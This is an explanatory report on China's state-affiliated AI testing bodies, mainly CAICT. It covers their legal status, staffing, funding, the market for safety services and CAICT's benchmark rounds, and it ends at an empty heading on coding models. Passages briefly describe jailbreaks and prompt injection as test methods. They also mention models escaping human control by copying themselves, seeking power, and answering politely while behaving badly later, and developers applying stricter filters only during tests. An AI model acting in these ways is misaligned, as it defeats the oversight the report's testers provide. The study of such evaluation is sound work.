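# State-affiliated research institutes and China's capacity to evaluate AI

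## The Chinese bodies that test AI, and who controls them

AI evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. In China, most of the people who do this work on the state's behalf work for ministry research academies, laboratories funded by city governments, or university institutes, or on committees that write technical standards. "State-affiliated institute" is a loose term for these bodies. The state owns, supervises or founded them, but most of their staff are not civil servants.

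A government that wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid can hire its own experts to find out, or it can call on institutes that already employ them. Britain and the United States mostly hired their own, starting in late 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until its rebranding in June 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

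The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It had already been testing other organisations' AI systems for five years when the British and American AI safety institutes opened, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. As far as Elmgren and Guest could tell, though, CAICT's tests from 2021 mostly measured how useful a product was, for instance how well it translated, and had little to do with danger.

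### What a tester needs

Skilled staff are only the beginning. The capacity to evaluate AI has five parts, and a gap in one of them can make the other four nearly worthless:

1. People who understand how models work and, for the worst risks, people who know biology, chemistry or hacking.
2. Methods, meaning question sets, simulated tasks and rules for scoring the results.
3. Computing power to run the tests, which for a large model or a long task can mean a great many specialised chips.
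4. Access to models. A tester with nothing but the public chat window can type in questions. A tester who gets the model before release, or a copy without its safeguards, can learn much more about what it could do in the wrong hands.
5. Authority to make a developer submit a model, and to do something about a bad result.

In China, the computing power, expertise and authority needed to test AI are spread across different organisations. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has computing power, and supplied it for two of the country's most advanced models of 2021. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has people and methods. The authority belongs mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet censor and lead AI regulator, which must review a generative AI service before a company offers it to the public. CAICT cannot block a release,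 but companies still bring it their models. Several experts told Elmgren and Guest that an important reason is that a good score helps to sell the product. This gives CAICT access to models, but a company that wants to hide a problem with its model has little reason to submit it.

### The public institution

The usual legal form for a state research academy is the *shiye danwei*, or public institution. The State Council, China's cabinet, defines it in the *Provisional Regulations for the Registration and Management of Public Institutions* (1998, revised 2004) as a service organisation that a state body sets up, or that another organisation sets up with state assets, for the public benefit. It works in education, science, culture, health or a similar field. Most Chinese universities and public hospitals have this form, so it is not unusual for a testing academy to have it.

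A public institution differs from a ministry in that it is a separate legal person that provides a service. To register, it needs official approval, premises, suitable staff, a source of money and the ability to answer for its own debts and damages. It opens its own bank account, and it does not normally make rules or fine anybody. It also does not hire through the civil service examination. Under the State Council's personnel rules, *事业单位人事管理条例* (2014), it recruits new staff through open advertisement, except for secret posts, state placements and appointments from above. The same rules place its staff under the principle that the Communist Party manages officials and talent.

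A public institution may earn income, but unlike a company, it must spend that income on its stated purpose and submit its accounts to state auditors. By 31 March each year it reports to the authority that approved it and to a registrar. The registrar belongs to the branch of government that also sets staff quotas, the number of permanent posts each institution may fill. An institution must register any profit-making arm as a business with separate accounts.

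A public institution can sell its services like a firm while a ministry controls its purpose and top appointments. CAICT, for example, calls itself a research public institution directly under MIIT in its brochure *产品服务导册* (2021), and offers testing, certification and consulting to governments and businesses. It also says it has taken a leading part in supporting the drafting of 17 national policy documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013. "Supporting" could mean a lot or a little, and a sales brochure is not a neutral source, but an outside profile gives a similar picture. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes CAICT experts contributing to the Cybersecurity Law, sitting on standards working groups and certifying equipment in 5G trials. The same academy can help write a rule, help write the standard that gives the rule its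 detail, and then charge companies for the test. This saves time because the testers know exactly what the rule was for, but it also leaves few people with both the knowledge and the motive to point out that a test is bad.

### How close the state stands

"State-affiliated" covers several degrees of control. CAICT is at the closely controlled end, and so is a less familiar MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. In English the centre calls itself an emergency response team for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and utilities. A directory entry from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, *China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team (CIC)*, lists it as a public institution dating from 1959 that offers testing and certification. CAICT is two years older, according to GSA, a mobile industry association.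 Neither was founded to work on AI, but the centre moved further into the field in July 2026, when it started work on a shared safety benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) for large models, as ITBear科技资讯 reported in *国家工业信息安全中心启动大模型安全测评基准建设* (2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods) among the project's concerns.

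Other ministries have their own testers. The Third Research Institute belongs to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center looks for flaws in computer products, and outside analysts generally treat it as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a mid-2026 guide to the bureaucracy, that the Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

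The standards committee TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body, but Sheehan places it under the CAC, along with CNCERT, the national coordinator for responses to cyberattacks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives one reason the arrangement suits the CAC, which can keep shaping the field through TC260's technical documents without issuing new binding rules. Sheehan warns that his charts contain some informed speculation, and that in places control is exercised without formal authority or exists only on paper. The same caution applies to the second column of the table below.

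Shanghai's government funds the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Beijing's government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Both laboratories build large models as well as test them, so their staff know first-hand how a model comes to behave as it does, but each laboratory also has an interest in how its own models score. In early 2024, CAICT ran a first round of safety tests on eight models, two of which came from these laboratories.

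| Body | Supervisor or founder | Legal form | Founded | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | MIIT | Public institution | 1957 | Has tested AI systems since 2018; runs the Fangsheng test platform |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | MIIT | Public institution | 1959 | Leads a safety benchmark for large models, begun in July 2026 |
| CNCERT | CAC | Public institution | 2001 | Co-wrote the 2025 national framework of AI risks; sits on a working group for safety evaluation |
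| Third Research Institute | Ministry of Public Security | Public institution | 1978 | Helped to draft a guide for testing models that handle images as well as text |
| China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Ministry of State Security, by most outside accounts | Public institution | Late 1990s | Looks for security flaws in information technology |
| TC260 | Standardization Administration on paper, CAC in practice | Standards committee | 2002 | Writes the standard behind the compulsory tests of generative AI |
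| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | Government-funded research institute | 2020 | Runs the OpenCompass test platform; builds tests for severe risks |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing city government and Ministry of Science and Technology | Government-funded research institute | 2018 | Runs the FlagEval test platform |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing city government and partners | Research institute | 2024 | Set out to build a system for assessing AI ethics and safety |
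| Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University | University institute | 2020 | Studies policy and hosts international talks; does not test models |

The table includes Tsinghua's institute because its head, Xue Lan, and its honorary president, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, have both spoken often about severe AI risks and are well connected to policymakers. Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy are members of CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*.

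### The 2024 survey

Much of what English-language readers know about these bodies comes from a survey by Elmgren and Guest. China had no official AI safety institute in October 2024, so they looked for organisations doing the work of one. They first searched English-language writing on Chinese AI governance for names. They then searched in Mandarin on Google and Sogou, a Chinese search engine, for two translations of "AI safety institute" and for "AI safety" together with words for testing, standards and diplomacy. They also searched Chinese government websites. The survey included organisations that had close ties to the government and did at least one of the three core jobs of the British and American institutes: technical research (which includes testing), standards, and cooperation.

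Elmgren and Guest judged five bodies to be the most promising partners for foreign institutes. They recommended CAICT for evaluations; the Shanghai laboratory for evaluations, technical research and cooperation; TC260 for standards; and the Beijing academy and Tsinghua's institute for cooperation.

Elmgren and Guest were assessing whom a foreign institute should talk to, so their judgements don't rank these bodies by power or by ability to test AI. They considered the CAC an undesirable partner because it is a censor, but noted that it is the body most likely to stop a dangerous model from reaching the Chinese market. They had doubts about Peng Cheng Laboratory because of its military links, but thought it might be well suited to testing what AI can do in hacking because it is also a cyber range, where people practise attack and defence on simulated networks. The police institute appears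 only as the co-author of a standard. A survey of open sources will always reveal more about laboratories that publish than about security agencies that don't, so the evidence is thinnest for the bodies that probably know most about cyberattacks.

In November 2024, Elmgren and Guest suggested in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, a companion article to their survey, that China might form an official counterpart from existing bodies. By August 2025, they had added a note to the survey's online summary, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, saying that China had done so and that most members of CnAISDA were institutions they had already described.

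### One word for safety and security

Chinese AI testers use the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", for work that English speakers would put in quite different categories.

Some *anquan* tests check for banned content. FlagEval, the Beijing academy's platform, has a category called "Safety and values". Its documentation, which Elmgren and Guest reproduce, lists answers that harm the national image, deny the guiding role of Marxism or slander the Communist Party's leaders. It also lists problems familiar to British or American testers, such as leaking private data or helping with crime. In 2024 the platform had no test of whether a model could escape human control, for instance by copying itself to another server, though UK AISI was already developing such tests.

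Other *anquan* tests are about hacking. On 14 September 2026 a city testing centre in Shanghai opened a public platform for what it calls generative AI *anquan* testing. The city's economy and informatisation commission publicised the platform in *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026). One module checks a model's answers for illegal content, bias and factual errors. Another looks for vulnerabilities in software code and covers more than 20 programming languages. Several AI agents divide up the code and scan it, another agent removes false alarms, and the resulting report shows how an attacker could trigger each flaw. A company could use either module and truthfully report that it had done an *anquan* test.

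The third kind of test covers severe risks: AI systems helping with biological, chemical or large cyber attacks, or escaping human control. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published results from such tests in 2025.

The word "controllable", which often appears with *anquan* in Party documents, is just as ambiguous. It has usually meant that China controls its own AI technology, and only sometimes that people control AI systems.

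For most of the past five years, Sheehan writes, the CAC used its compulsory tests mainly to keep politically unwelcome material out of model outputs. Over roughly the last two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to psychological harm, AI-assisted cyberattacks and the practical risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In 2025 TC260 and CNCERT published a framework of AI risks that gives considerable space to loss of human control, and a new TC260 working group is now turning the framework's categories into technical standards.

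## How the institutes recruit, pay and earn money

Standards for severe risks are of little use without people who can carry out the tests. The number of testers at an institute depends on how many permanent posts the state allows, how much money the institute can find for other staff, and whether technology companies make the testers better offers.

### Permanent posts

A permanent post at a public institution counts against its staff quota, or *bianzhi*. The ministry or city that supervises the institution requests the posts, and the government's staffing office decides how many to approve. An academy that wins a big testing contract can't create permanent posts for the work on its own. It has to wait until somebody leaves or persuade its supervisor to request more posts.

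Under the State Council's 2014 personnel rules, new employees sign contracts that normally run for at least three years, and they can generally resign with 30 days' notice. Even so, quota posts have a reputation as jobs for life.

The central government holds the national civil-service examination each year to fill jobs in ministries and their local branches. Recruits become civil servants, with a separate quota. The examination mostly tests general reasoning and policy writing. A public institution can instead choose tests to suit its own vacancies, so an AI laboratory could examine applicants on machine learning.

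Recruitment for quota posts can still be narrow. For 2026 the National Immigration Administration, 国家移民管理局, advertised 16 such posts at two of its public institutions, including an IT research institute. Applicants had to be new graduates of Chinese universities or people still without a job within two years of graduating. Those from outside Beijing had to qualify for permanent residence in the city, and the usual age limit was 38. Successful candidates also received police ranks, so these terms are not a guide to how CAICT recruits. But an institute that hired testers on similar terms would exclude people with ten years' experience of breaking into computer networks, even if it recruited bright graduates.

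Such a post has benefits besides salary, such as permanent registration in Beijing, which makes it easier to send a child to a state school there. Many young graduates would accept considerably lower pay to get this registration.

### Contract staff and subsidiary companies

An institution that has filled its quota can hire people on contract. In 2026 the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences sought up to 40 administrative staff through "talent dispatch", in which a staffing agency is normally the legal employer (中国科学院大学, 2026). Applicants needed a master's degree and could be no older than 35. The first contract ran for four years, including six months' probation. Pay would follow the university's rules for clerks, and staff would receive the standard social insurance and housing contributions.

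Research posts can be even less secure than those office jobs. *2026年北京市科研助理岗位开发及发布情况汇总表（第一批）*, a list of research-assistant vacancies from Beijing's science and technology commission, includes five posts helping with animal experiments at a brain research institute. The institute hoped the recruits would stay at least one or two years. For two other kinds of assistant, it preferred applicants with long-term plans, which suggests that people often leave sooner than it would like.

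A third route is to hire through a company. CAICT has set one up in Baoding, a city south-west of Beijing, to house test centres for 5G, connected vehicles and other technologies. The company has a page on Zhaopin, a commercial jobs site. A company doesn't need quota posts, so it can hire engineers when work comes in and let them go when it runs out.

None of these notices is for an AI safety tester, and the mix of quota and contract staff probably varies a lot between institutes. But the notices show why a limit on permanent posts mostly affects job security and need not limit the number of people doing the work.

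### CAICT's people and customers

CAICT already had laboratories, standards writers and a routine for testing other companies' products when it turned to AI. It was formerly the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, according to DigiChina. A telecommunications academy needs all three because phones and network equipment from different makers have to work together.

The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another public institution directly under MIIT, gives some idea of the scale of these organisations. In a 2025 recruitment notice, CCID reported more than 2,600 staff, of whom over 53%, or nearly 1,400 people, had a master's degree or doctorate (中国电子信息产业发展研究院, 2025). They are spread over 19 policy research institutes, a software testing centre and 20 companies that CCID controls, and presumably few of them work on AI safety. CAICT's total headcount would also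 be a poor guide to how many people it has for testing dangerous models.

The CCID notice was for postdoctoral researchers. Hiring them is another way to cope with a shortage of permanent posts, because an academy can employ someone with recent research experience for a fixed period and then decide whether to offer a longer job. CCID has run a postdoctoral programme since 2002 and trains people jointly with Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and others. CAICT can also get research done by people it does not employ. It houses an MIIT "key laboratory" for AI evaluation, which issued an open call for research projects in 2024, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

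CAICT's 2021 brochure shows that its customers include both technology companies and the state that regulates them. CCID, which has a similar range of customers, reports having served more than 20 ministries, 400 local governments and 5,000 businesses since 2000. It also runs conferences and helps arrange investment.

It is uncertain how much of CAICT's income comes from AI testing, but the number of customers gives a rough idea of demand. Elmgren and Guest found that its AI laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies in 2021, bringing its total to almost 300. By March 2024 CAICT had also tested more than 60 large models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax. These counts show that CAICT had dozens of paying or potentially paying customers, but not whether the work is growing, because a translation product and a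 large language model need very different tests.

CAICT manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and research bodies that includes many more potential customers. By 2021 it had over 500 members, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. Apart from any income from membership, the alliance is valuable to CAICT because members discuss what a test should cover with the people who run it, and some later submit a product.

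### Shanghai AI Laboratory's city money and university ties

Shanghai AI Laboratory receives city funding, and possibly national funding, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, so it appears to rely less on customers. Its researchers can spend months on a test that no company has requested. But the city has its own reasons for funding the laboratory, whose stated aims are to support China's AI industry and produce original AI research, and do not include safety. If Shanghai's leaders decided that safety tests were slowing the industry down, the laboratory might struggle to continue them.

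The Shanghai AI Laboratory recruits from both companies and universities. Its first director, Tang Xiao'ou, founded the computer-vision company SenseTime and was a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Tang died in late 2023. His successor, Zhou Bowen, had worked at IBM for many years and holds a chair at Tsinghua. Some staff also had links to SenseTime in 2024, though Elmgren and Guest did not try to measure how many.

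Joint appointments let a laboratory use a professor's time without paying a full salary or persuading them to give up a university post. The laboratory also trains doctoral students jointly with universities. These students cost much less than experienced engineers and usually know the latest methods. But they need to publish something new to graduate, while a good testing programme involves running much the same test on model after model. They also leave when they finish, unless the laboratory can offer them a job.

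China's AI safety research is closely tied to universities. *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Concordia AI identified 28 key groups working on the safety of the most advanced AI, 20 of them at universities. These groups and others published 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to roughly one in ten. Publishing papers is different from running a test programme, but a laboratory that co-authors this much has a large pool of people to recruit from, most of them employed elsewhere.

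### Competition for staff

Under the 2014 rules, pay at a public institution consists of basic pay, performance pay and allowances. Higher authorities normally approve the total that an institution may spend on performance pay, with some exceptions for highly skilled people. An academy that earns more from testing therefore can't necessarily raise its best testers' pay in proportion. It also has no shares to offer them.

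Companies have more freedom, and some now want the same people. In October 2026 ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, announced plans for a department to work on model safety and on keeping models in line with human intentions, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). It would be the first such department at a leading Chinese AI developer. Until recently, people in China who wanted to test models for severe risks had few places to work other than universities and state-backed laboratories.

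CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) treats the intense competition for AI researchers in general as a central part of the rivalry between the two countries. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek probably pay a strong researcher more than CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory can, but without salaries for comparable jobs, the gap cannot be reliably estimated. It may also be much smaller for a test engineer than for someone who could lead the training of a new model.

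### The market for safety services

In March 2026, Nick Corvino investigated the sellers and prices of AI safety services in China for ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Demand comes mainly from registration, the CAC's compulsory review of public generative AI services. Corvino searched for AI testing on Taobao, a shopping website, and messaged several sellers, posing as a student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's models. The first sellers asked technical questions that Corvino could not answer, and broke off contact. Corvino then used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help develop a better cover story, and got as far as discussing prices.

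Sellers quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for help with a full registration. One offered to write the documents in 15 working days and promised a full refund if the application failed. The regulator's review would then take about four months. A start-up may recover some of the fee, because many cities pay companies that register a model, sometimes hundreds of thousands of yuan or more. Cities often limit these payments to local firms or first-time applicants.

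The refund gives the seller a strong reason to produce documents that will pass, but no reason to look for dangers the regulator won't ask about, and finding one could only delay the payment. The sellers' prices show that customers at the cheapest end of the market are paying mostly for paperwork. They are weak evidence of what CAICT charges, because these sellers have no official standing.

More established firms offer actual testing. RealAI, for example, sells content filters, monitoring after release and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also publishes research on loss of control. BotSmart uses its own model to check other models' answers, including for "ideological alignment". Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase sell similar services, often extending their older cybersecurity products. Zhipu has said publicly that it uses NetEase's services to test for dangerous capabilities before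 deployment, which goes well beyond checking for banned content.

BotSmart puts the size of China's AI safety market at more than 89 billion yuan in 2024, rising to 242 billion by 2028. Corvino is rightly sceptical of these figures. BotSmart gives an annual growth rate of 22.3%, but growing from 89 to 242 billion in four years would take about 28% a year. Registration can account for only a tiny part of the total. Corvino counted a little over 6,000 filings. Even at the top price of ¥80,000 each, 6,000 filings would come to 480 million yuan, or about half of one per cent of BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone. The rest of the market, if it exists, may be ordinary cybersecurity relabelled as AI safety.

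Corvino also doubts that demand for deeper testing will grow by itself. Many companies build on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) whose original developers have already been through the regulator's review, so these companies have less new material to check. Regulators have also reacted little when leading Chinese models have done badly on tests for severe risks. AI agents could change this if the government held companies liable for whatever their agents did. The companies would then need testers who could find unexpected behaviour, because checking against a list of forbidden words would not be enough.

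### Who else could pay

In the West, foundations pay for much of the research on severe AI risks, so the work doesn't need a paying customer. China has little such funding. In a second ChinaTalk essay, on 5 October 2026, Corvino described independent safety researchers there as having "basically no money", according to EconoTimes. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* also covered AI safety funding in its 15 October 2026 issue.

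Funding for AI safety is short even though Chinese charities received donations worth about 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. Nobody has worked out how much of that reached AI safety. About three quarters of all donations came from businesses, which may be reluctant to pay for research that could embarrass a major technology company. Foreign foundations can't easily make up the shortfall because a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account.

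Researchers therefore have good reason to join a university or a state-backed laboratory, or to sell their services. This strengthens the institutes, because talented testers have few independent places to work. But it also means few people outside the state and the industry can afford to repeat an institute's test to check the result.

### What fees do to a tester

An institute with its own income has some protection from politics. Companies will go on paying for tests as long as the results help them sell products, even if a new minister loses interest in AI safety or a city needs to cut spending. The institute can use the money to hire contract staff without waiting for the next budget. CAICT's sister academy CCID has so many customers that it could probably offend any one of them without losing much income.

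This protection is limited because some of the "earned" income comes from governments. When a city pays an academy for advice, the payment counts as earned income, but it comes out of the city's budget and may stop when that budget shrinks. Sales to companies also fluctuate. There are far fewer developers of large models than buyers of general technology consulting, so an AI testing team may depend much more on a few big customers than its parent academy does.

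The more serious problem is that the company being tested often pays for the test. Credit-rating agencies have long had the same problem, because the borrowers whose bonds they rate also pay them. Even without falsifying results, CAICT's staff might drop a test that every customer fails, tell a company in advance what the test covers, or agree to keep a bad score quiet. CAICT usually publishes its safety results without naming the models, according to issue 26 of AI Safety in China. Anonymity probably persuades more companies to take part, which gives CAICT a better view of the industry, but the public can't tell which products to avoid.

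CAICT has reasons to be strict. A certificate that everybody gets is worth very little to a buyer, so a tester has to fail some applicants to stay in business. MIIT also has an interest in getting accurate information about the industry it supervises, and it can remove CAICT's leaders. These checks probably work best for faults that customers notice. People will complain if a translation tool with a high score translates badly, but if a model with a high score could help someone make a biological weapon, the error may stay hidden until after the harm is done.

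Fees may also affect which tests an institute runs. In 2025 CAICT's published safety benchmark results covered only false answers and the security of coding models, both of which a business would want to know about before buying. In February 2026 CAICT extended the benchmark to deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests it then announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. This is what one would expect if customers were choosing the tests.

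But it is weak evidence, because other explanations fit equally well. Tests for severe risks take longer to build and need specialists in biology or hacking, whom a telecommunications academy may not have. Official priorities matter too. A CAICT report summarised in issue 24 of AI Safety in China describes Chinese tests as focused more on compliance with domestic laws and values, and foreign tests as focused more on severe risks. An institute funded entirely by state grants might well make the same choices.

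The same issue also covers a test that CAICT could run without a customer. CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.AI) and released the full results. Anyone can download such models, so their developers did not have to submit them or pay. CAICT could test many of China's most capable models for severe risks in the same way, if it or MIIT were willing to pay. Alternatively, the CAC could require tests for severe risks as part of registration. Companies would then have to pay for them, and the fees that now fund checks for banned content would help to fund biologists and hackers. Companies would still want the cheapest test that the CAC would accept, so someone they do not pay would have to check the test's quality.

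## How CAICT runs its safety tests

A company that signs up for one of CAICT's safety tests and does well gets a certificate some months later. The certificate's value depends on which questions CAICT asked and how its staff decided whether an answer was safe.

### From registration to certificate

By mid-March 2026 CAICT was inviting Chinese companies to register for its first batch of safety tests of the year. It planned to test in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese. For a separate 2026 assessment of AI platforms for marketing and customer service, CAICT asked companies to scan a QR code and fill in an online registration form by 30 June.

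The safety round had five categories. ChinAI picks out an example from each:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | Safety of coding models |
| Development platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for building large models |
| Applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| AI used for security | Automation of security work by AI agents |
| Infrastructure | "Autonomy rate" of AI coding |

CAICT uses *anquan* very broadly here. A coding model does badly if it writes malware on request, while an agent in the fourth category presumably does badly if it is poor at security work, which is a fault in a security product but not a danger in itself.

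The announcement gave few details, but CAICT's earlier rounds and other tests show more of the process. One early step is to turn broad aims into checkable items. In April 2026 CAICT began testing "skills", packaged instructions that an AI agent can load to do a particular job. GMT8 Press' *China Information and Communications Research Institute initiates the first batch* (2026) lists three aims for a skill: it should work reliably, run only under control and comply with the rules. CAICT divided these aims into 15 indicators and then into more than 70 items.

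Companies have a say in what CAICT checks. Its laboratory for phones and other devices drafted a security standard for AI devices. According to CAICT, the video company Kuaishou hosted a meeting about the draft with device makers, chip designers and telecoms operators. These firms know how their products fail, but they also have a reason to oppose requirements their products would not meet.

Companies also help write test questions. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of short questions that test whether a model gets facts right on safety topics. Two of the 12 authors work at CAICT and most of the others at Alibaba, whose models CAICT tests. CAICT may not use these questions in its certified rounds, but if it did, Alibaba would have seen some of the test in advance.

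For its main safety test, CAICT can draw on a bank of 400,000 Chinese-language questions covering text, images and video, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. The first round, in early 2024, used 7,343 questions, less than 2% of that number. A large bank makes it harder for a company to do well in one round by training its model on the previous round's questions.

A question-and-answer test needs very little access to the model. CAICT can send the questions through the same paid interface that software companies use, or download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. At least six of the eight models in the first round were open-weight, including Meta's Llama 2, so CAICT could have tested them without asking their developers. A developer that runs its own model could apply stricter filters during the test than its customers get. CAICT could catch this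 by asking some of the same questions from an ordinary customer's account.

CAICT gave each model in the first round two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score adds the share it refused to answer. A model that answered 700 of 1,000 questions well, refused 200 and answered 100 badly would have a responsibility score of 70% and a safety score of 90%. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score and a responsibility score of zero, so a buyer needs to see both.

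Both scores weight every question equally, so a usable recipe for a dangerous chemical counts the same as a sexist joke. A model with a safety score of 99% on 7,343 questions has given about 73 bad answers, and its score would be the same if all 73 were about dangerous chemicals.

CAICT also has to judge whether each answer is accurate and appropriate. If all eight models answered every question, the first round produced 58,744 answers, and one person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 12 weeks of full-time work. CAICT probably uses software to mark most answers and has experts review the doubtful ones. If so, outsiders would need to know how often the experts overrule the software before putting much trust in small differences between scores.

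### Why companies volunteer

Companies seem to take part mainly because a good score helps sell their product, so CAICT has to make its scores worth advertising. The safety benchmark is part of a larger testing platform called Fangsheng, named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. Fangsheng appears to be the third version of a system that CAICT launched in 2022. The platform also tests what models can do and whether products are ready for use, so a company that wants a good capability ranking is already dealing with the people who run the safety test.

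Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal* shows how a company can use a ranking to promote its models. CAICT's industry alliance, the AIIA, announced benchmark results for the first quarter of 2025 at a members' meeting in Nanjing. The article calls the benchmark "FactTesting", but it appears to be Fangsheng. The alliance had tested more than 200 models over six rounds, and the article presents two of Baidu's as leaders, Wenxin 4.5 in basic ability and Wenxin X1 in reasoning. Baidu is not a neutral source on its own results, but a company can only write an article like this if the tester names the top models.

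Besides bringing in customers, the alliance developed the safety benchmark jointly with CAICT through its safety committee. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. In December 2024 the alliance published voluntary safety commitments for AI companies. Yu helped launch an expanded version in Shanghai in July 2025, which added commitments on international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced AI. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, CAICT said it would work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing.

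Public commitments to manage severe risks could lead companies that do not need a certificate to take CAICT's tests, since signatories would find it awkward to refuse. But the commitments are voluntary, and CAICT cannot punish a signatory that refuses.

The alliance can also organise tests quickly when a new product worries the government. OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026, and several agencies issued warnings about it. The alliance focused on the cloud companies that hosted OpenClaw. It collected examples of good practice from them and ran security tests, according to AI Safety in China. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed the alliance's commitments on agent safety in early February.

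### The first benchmark

CAICT published the first results of its AI Safety Benchmark on 10 April 2024. The questions fell into 12 groups. Several would be familiar to testers anywhere, such as those on violence, pornography, dangerous chemicals, leaks of personal data, and bias over gender, religion or ethnicity. Others covered company secrets, intellectual property, psychological pressure, and public order and morality, and one tested for "anti-human tendencies".

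By August CAICT had rearranged the benchmark under three headings: social ethics, data leaks, and "bottom lines and red lines", which covered illegal and politically sensitive content. Social ethics included a subheading for "AI consciousness", which was divided into anti-human inclinations and what Elmgren and Guest translate as "appeals for rights".

The translation is uncertain because the Chinese words for "rights" and "power" are both pronounced *quanli* and differ by one written character. CAICT's diagram of the benchmark contained two obvious typing errors, so Elmgren and Guest considered whether CAICT had meant "power". They decided that "rights" was more likely, because Chinese legal scholars have used the same phrase about AI systems asking for rights. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 check on three Chinese safety benchmarks, translates the item as "appeal for power". The difference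 matters because a chatbot that asks for rights may unsettle its users, while an AI system that tries to gain power is one of the main worries of people who study loss of control.

CAICT tested what a model writes in reply to a question. This is weak evidence of what the model would do if it had access to a computer and a reason to avoid being switched off, because a model can give a polite answer about humanity and still behave badly later. CAICT's stated concerns went beyond what it tested. In a 2024 report on Fangsheng, it called the hidden safety risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI could take over from humanity.

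The August update also added attack methods. A jailbreak is a prompt that persuades a model to ignore its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as part of a story. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tried such attacks on seven language models and nine models that also handle other input, such as images. This improved on asking the questions directly, since people who want dangerous help will try more than one wording.

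### Narrower results in 2025

CAICT's next quarterly results, published on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucinations. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes results for 15 models, all of which had hallucination rates above 10%, some much higher than others.

Shi Lin, who heads the safety department at CAICT's AI institute, divided hallucination into three types at a seminar run by the *Global Times*, a state newspaper. A model can invent facts, contradict itself in a long text, or produce an image that does not match the words. A hallucination rate of 10% could be harmless or serious, depending on the mix of types and how hard the questions were.

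The choice of subject was understandable, since inaccurate or false content was the problem with AI applications that people mentioned most, at 42.2%, in a survey the newspaper cited. It also fits CAICT's own priorities. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gave loss of control medium-low priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely to happen soon, though it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. AI Safety in China called it surprising that the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks, since Yu had spoken publicly about their importance.

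The weakness of this ranking is that CAICT may not have a test ready in time if it waits to develop one until a risk looks likely.

In mid-2025 Ding concluded that the benchmark's scope had shrunk. In March 2026 he wrote in ChinAI that he had been wrong, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. The published results for 2025 were still narrower than the first benchmark, but the coding tests were more demanding than anything in it.

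### Fifteen coding models

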